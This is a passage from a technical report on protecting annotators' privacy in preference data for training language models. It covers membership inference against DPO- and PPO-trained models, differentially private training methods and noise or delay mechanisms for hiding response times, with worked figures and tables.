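The totals are worst cases. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether an annotator always chose A or always chose B. At ε = 0.1 per label, the evidence reaches its maximum only if all 200 published labels agree, which practically never happens when the software flips nearly half of them. A typical published record would change the attacker's odds by a factor of about 3. A tighter rule, advanced composition, lowers the total from 20 to about 9 if the collector accepts a δ of 1 in 100,000, but that is still too high to promise the annotator much privacy.

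### What a trained model reveals about its preference data

A company that never publishes its preference records can still leak them through the model it trains. Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, designed one for preference records. The attacker has a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and calculates

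score = p(preferred) / p₀(preferred) − p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)

where p is the probability the tuned model gives a response and p₀ is the probability from a reference model, such as the same model before preference training. A high score suggests that the model trained on this record.

The result depended on the training method. In standard RLHF, developers train a reward model on the preferences and then use it to train the chatbot, often with an algorithm called PPO. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the preference pairs. Feng and colleagues measured the attack by the chance that a random record from the training data scores higher than a random record from outside it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the language model Mistral-7B, trained on ranked Stack Exchange answers, the figure was 0.93 with DPO and 0.52 with PPO.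 With film reviews, an easier task, it was only 0.56 even with DPO.

Attackers may not need the exact starting model. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a smaller reference model from the same family, the attack on Stack Exchange data still scored 0.88. The attack does need the probabilities that the tuned model gives to particular responses, so it suits open models better than closed ones.

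This attack does not reveal anyone's identity, and the attacker must already have the text of the record. But someone who knows the prompt and both responses could calculate the score with each response as the preferred one, and its sign would suggest which response the annotator chose. Feng and colleagues did not test this. This inference matters most when the attacker already knows who judged the prompt, as a vendor would.

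### Training with differential privacy

The methods designed for human feedback differ mainly in the unit they protect. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, protect only the label. They observed that swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a DPO record changes the record's effect on the model only along one direction, which depends on the text alone. Their method therefore adds randomness only in that direction, by randomly rescaling each record's contribution to the training objective. They report better results than earlier private methods on models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each further pass over the data uses more of the privacy budget.

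Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole record because users' prompts may be sensitive. Their example is a prompt from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, who could be identified without a name. Protecting only the label would leave this prompt exposed.

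Cho and Sun apply DP only to the reward model. The training procedure, DP-SGD, calculates how each record would change the model, shortens any change longer than a set limit, and adds random noise in proportion to that limit. The reward model then chooses the best of several answers from an ordinary public model. Under the post-processing rule, this step uses no additional privacy budget. They also freeze most of the reward model and train only its final layer, which keeps each record's effect small.

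For a reward model with d parameters and n records, they prove that the gap in quality from the best possible chatbot is at most of order

d / n + d / (n²ε²)

The first term is the ordinary error from limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy, which shrinks much faster as the dataset grows. They tested the method on 40,000 dialogues from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, and measured how often each method ranked the preferred response above the rejected one in 8,000 pairs outside the training data:

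| ε | DP on the reward model only | DP applied to DPO | DP on both stages of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58.9% | 51.9% | 53.0% |
| 1 | 59.4% | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| 2 | 59.7% | 52.0% | 52.8% |

Guessing would score 50 percent, so the two alternatives learned almost nothing. The comparison is slightly uneven because Cho and Sun scored their method by the reward model's ratings and the others by the probabilities the chatbot gave to each response. The table also has no result without DP, so it doesn't show how much DP reduced quality. Reducing ε from 2 to 0.5 lowered the score by less than one percentage point. Cho and Sun attribute this small change to the frozen layers, which limit what the reward model can learn at any ε.

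Their guarantee covers one record. If one annotator had supplied 184 records, the average per annotator in MultiPref, the guarantee for that person would weaken from ε = 0.5 to ε = 184 × 0.5 = 92.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, protect all of one person's labels together and treat prompts and responses as public. They compare how the reward model's error depends on the number of people, n, and the number of labels each person gives, m. The formulas omit constants and logarithms, and the one for randomised response applies when m is large.

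| Method | Error | Effect of four times as many labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | d√m / (ε√n) | Doubles |
| AUP-RLHF, their method | d / √(nm) + d√d / (εn√m) | Halves |
| Lower bound for any user-level method | d / √(nm) + √d / (εn√m) | Halves |

With randomised response, a model gets worse as each person gives more labels, because each label gets a smaller share of that person's privacy budget. The lower bound shows that this loss comes from the method and is not necessary for protecting people. AUP-RLHF comes closer to the bound, although its privacy term is still larger by a factor of d.

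At each training step, AUP-RLHF computes one average model change per person from all of that person's labels. If people broadly agree, these averages move closer together as each person gives more labels. The method checks that most averages are close, drops people whose averages are far from the rest, and adds only enough noise to hide the differences that remain.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a summarisation task with 1,800 people and 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those the same model wrote before preference training. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, the privately trained version won 39 percent of comparisons at ε = 3 and 63 percent at ε = 8. Private preference training therefore made the model worse at ε = 3. It improved the model at ε = 8, but the formal guarantee there is weak because it allows up to 11.5 bits of evidence, more than the 7.8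 needed to single out one of MultiPref's 227 annotators.

Protecting the same number of labels also requires more noise when they come from fewer people. At ε = 3, the noise in AUP-RLHF rose from 0.14 with 5 labels per person to 0.46 with 50, because fewer people took part in each training step. Annotation projects are often hard to protect because they rely on a few people who do a lot of work.

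The theory also assumes that everyone shares one underlying set of preferences. Real annotators' preferences differ, so dropping the people who differ most could remove a minority's views from the model. In the earlier hypothetical pool, where eight people slightly preferred A and two strongly preferred B, the method might drop those two.

A formal privacy guarantee doesn't always stop an attack in practice. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) tested the attack by Feng and colleagues on models trained with DPO, using 1,000 records from the training data and 1,000 that were not in it. Ordinary training with DP did not reduce the attack's success enough. Training on artificial preference data generated with DP brought its success close to that of guessing, possibly because the training included no real records.

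### The file behind the model

These training methods limit what a model reveals, but they don't change the file of preference records, which holds the times next to the annotator codes. A vendor can still match that file to a shift log.

Randomised response changes only the choices in the file. A vendor that worked out the nurse's name from her submission times would still know everything the file records about her work except which responses she preferred.

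Methods that train on response times, such as ResponseRank, would need to define the protected label to include the response time as well as the choice. If the guarantee covered only the choice, the trained model could reveal how quickly someone answered. None of the private methods above trains on response times.

### Noise on response times

The standard way to release a number with DP is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its width, called the scale, is also the average size of the error. The collector sets it to

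scale = sensitivity / ε

where sensitivity is the most that one protected unit could change the number. A response time has no natural upper limit, so the collector must first cap it.

Suppose the cap is 300 seconds and ε is 1. A response time could be anything from 0 to 300 seconds, so its sensitivity is 300 and the noise has a scale of 300 seconds. Half the time, the nurse's 94.2 seconds would be published as a value below −114 or above 302. Such values would be almost useless, both individually and for ranking her judgments.

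Now suppose 10,000 people give one response time each and the collector publishes only the mean. One person can change the mean by at most 300 / 10,000 = 0.03 seconds, so the noise scale is 0.03 seconds. If individual times typically differ from the mean by 60 seconds, the mean already has a random error of about 0.6 seconds, and the added noise is too small to notice.

The collector can therefore share statistics about many people with almost no loss of accuracy, but individual times shared under the same guarantee are too noisy to be useful. To produce such accurate statistics, the collector has to see the true times. If people don't trust the collector and each adds noise to their own time before sending it, the noise in the mean is typically about 4 seconds, 100 times as much as when the collector adds the noise.

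Small pools and repeated judgments reduce the advantage. With 227 annotators, the collector can average each person's times and publish the mean of those averages. One person can change this mean by at most 300 / 227 = 1.3 seconds, which is acceptable. If the collector wants separate means for eight ranges of text length and everyone worked on all eight, it must split the privacy budget, and the noise scale rises to about 11 seconds for each mean. Publishing new means every week would use additional budget.

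Some uses of response times need averages over very few people. Training methods based on the drift-diffusion model use the average time for each comparison, and MultiPref has only four judgments per comparison. The sensitivity of such an average is 300 / 4 = 75 seconds, so the noise needed at ε = 1 would make it useless. For these methods, the collector would do better to train the reward model on the true times with DP and share the model.

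The formula also shows why the unstructured noise in the previous section protects less as response times accumulate. Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 30 seconds has a scale of about 21 seconds. With a cap of 300 seconds, that gives an ε of about 14 for one response time and about 1,400 for 100 of them.

### Delaying events as they happen

Some systems have to publish events, such as comments in an online discussion, as they happen, and can hide the timing only by delaying posts. Goldberg and colleagues, who showed how comments made close together can link two pseudonyms, proved that delays alone can't provide ε-DP if the system never posts fake comments and eventually posts every real one.

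If the protected unit is whether a comment exists, no comment can be published. Only comments that somebody wrote can appear, so publishing one would reveal that it exists.

Protecting only the time of a comment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system must hide shifts of up to 11 minutes. A comment written at 12:11 has zero probability of appearing before 12:11. Under ε-DP, a comment written at 12:00 must then also have zero probability of appearing before 12:11, since e^ε times zero is zero. In the same way, a comment written at 12:11 can't appear before 12:22, because one written at 12:22 couldn't, so the 12:00 comment can't either. Repeating this argument rules out every later time, so the system could never post the comment.

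The chain depends on exact zeros, which (ε, δ)-DP doesn't require. Goldberg and colleagues argue that delays would still be impractically long, growing in proportion to 1/δ, but their proof leaves out a factor of e^ε at each step, and the result doesn't seem to follow once that factor is included. The standard Laplace calculation gives a long but possible delay. Delaying every comment by about four hours on average, with noise of scale 22 minutes, would hide 11-minute shifts at ε = 0.5 and δ = 1 in 100,000.

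### One-sided protection

Goldberg and colleagues chose to weaken the definition in a different way. Comments that one person makes in a batch can expose their author, while separate ones reveal little, so their one-sided definition protects only the batched case:

Pr[M(batched) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(separate) ∈ S]

The two inputs differ in one pair of comments, which arrive either together in a batch or up to g minutes apart. Anything an observer might see when the comments are batched must also be reasonably likely when they are not. The reverse need not hold, so the observer may learn that two comments were not batched.

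Their method is the zero-inflated uniform mechanism. It delays each batched comment by a random time between g and a maximum, with every value in that range equally likely. For a separate comment, it either adds no delay, with probability 1 − η, or picks a random time between zero and the same maximum. The maximum is

ηg / (η − e^(−ε/2))

A lower η lets more separate comments through at once but makes the longest delays longer. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method that delays each comment independently has a better trade-off between the two average delays.

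With g = 11 minutes, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the maximum delay is about 50 minutes. The system posts two batched comments 11 to 50 minutes after they arrive. If the second had arrived separately, up to 11 minutes later, it could still have appeared at any of those times. A batched comment is 1.28 times as likely as a separate one to appear in any given minute of that range, because its delay is spread over 39 minutes instead of 50. For the pair, the factor is 1.28 × 1.28, or about 1.65, which is e^0.5. If a comment appears after 5 minutes, an observer knows it wasn't batched.

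The system must choose g, which should reflect how far apart comments would arrive without batching. Goldberg and colleagues suggest using a percentile of past gaps. If g is the 75th percentile and ε is 0.8, an attacker must wrongly flag at least 25 percent of unbatched pairs to catch 75 percent of batches.

### The cost on Wikipedia

Goldberg and colleagues tested the mechanism on the Wikipedia edits to articles about American politicians. About 20 percent of these edits were part of a batch. The researchers minimised the delay for batched edits, which sets η to 1, so no edit went through without delay. The average and longest delays, in minutes, were:

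| g | Average (ε = 0.5) | Longest (ε = 0.5) | Average (ε = 2) | Longest (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 31 | 54 | 15 | 22 |
| 36 minutes | 83 | 152 | 35 | 56 |
| 79 minutes | 192 | 360 | 77 | 129 |

At ε = 0.5, with an average delay of about 80 minutes, the attack found 65 percent of batched pairs, down from 85 percent, and 60 percent of the pairs it flagged were correct, down from 80 percent. Goldberg and colleagues give this result for g = 11 in their text, but the delay they quote there matches the 36-minute row of their table, so the result probably belongs to that row. With g = 79, the attack could still find 80 percent of batched pairs, but only 10 percent of those it flagged were correct.

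Defeating the attack therefore required about three hours of delay per edit. Even the shorter delays caused roughly 10 percent of edits to appear out of order within an article, which could confuse people who build on each other's changes. An attacker who knows how the mechanism works might also do better than the simple attacker in this test.

### Delays in feedback systems

Feedback collectors can usually avoid this trade-off, because nobody is waiting to reply to a preference record. Goldberg and colleagues point out that posting every comment together at the end of a fixed period removes all timing information. This would end the discussion in peer review, but a collector that publishes one dataset when a project finishes can do the same without that drawback, provided that it also deletes the times and shuffles the records.

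Delays matter more for a platform that sends votes to AI developers as they arrive. The delays would have to be long to hide a person's move from one annotation account to another. If the second session could otherwise have started up to a day later, g is 24 hours, and the average delay at ε = 0.5 is about 66 hours. That guarantee covers one move, so ten moves in a month would bring the total ε to 5. Sending the votes in monthly batches without times would be simpler and would protect annotators better.
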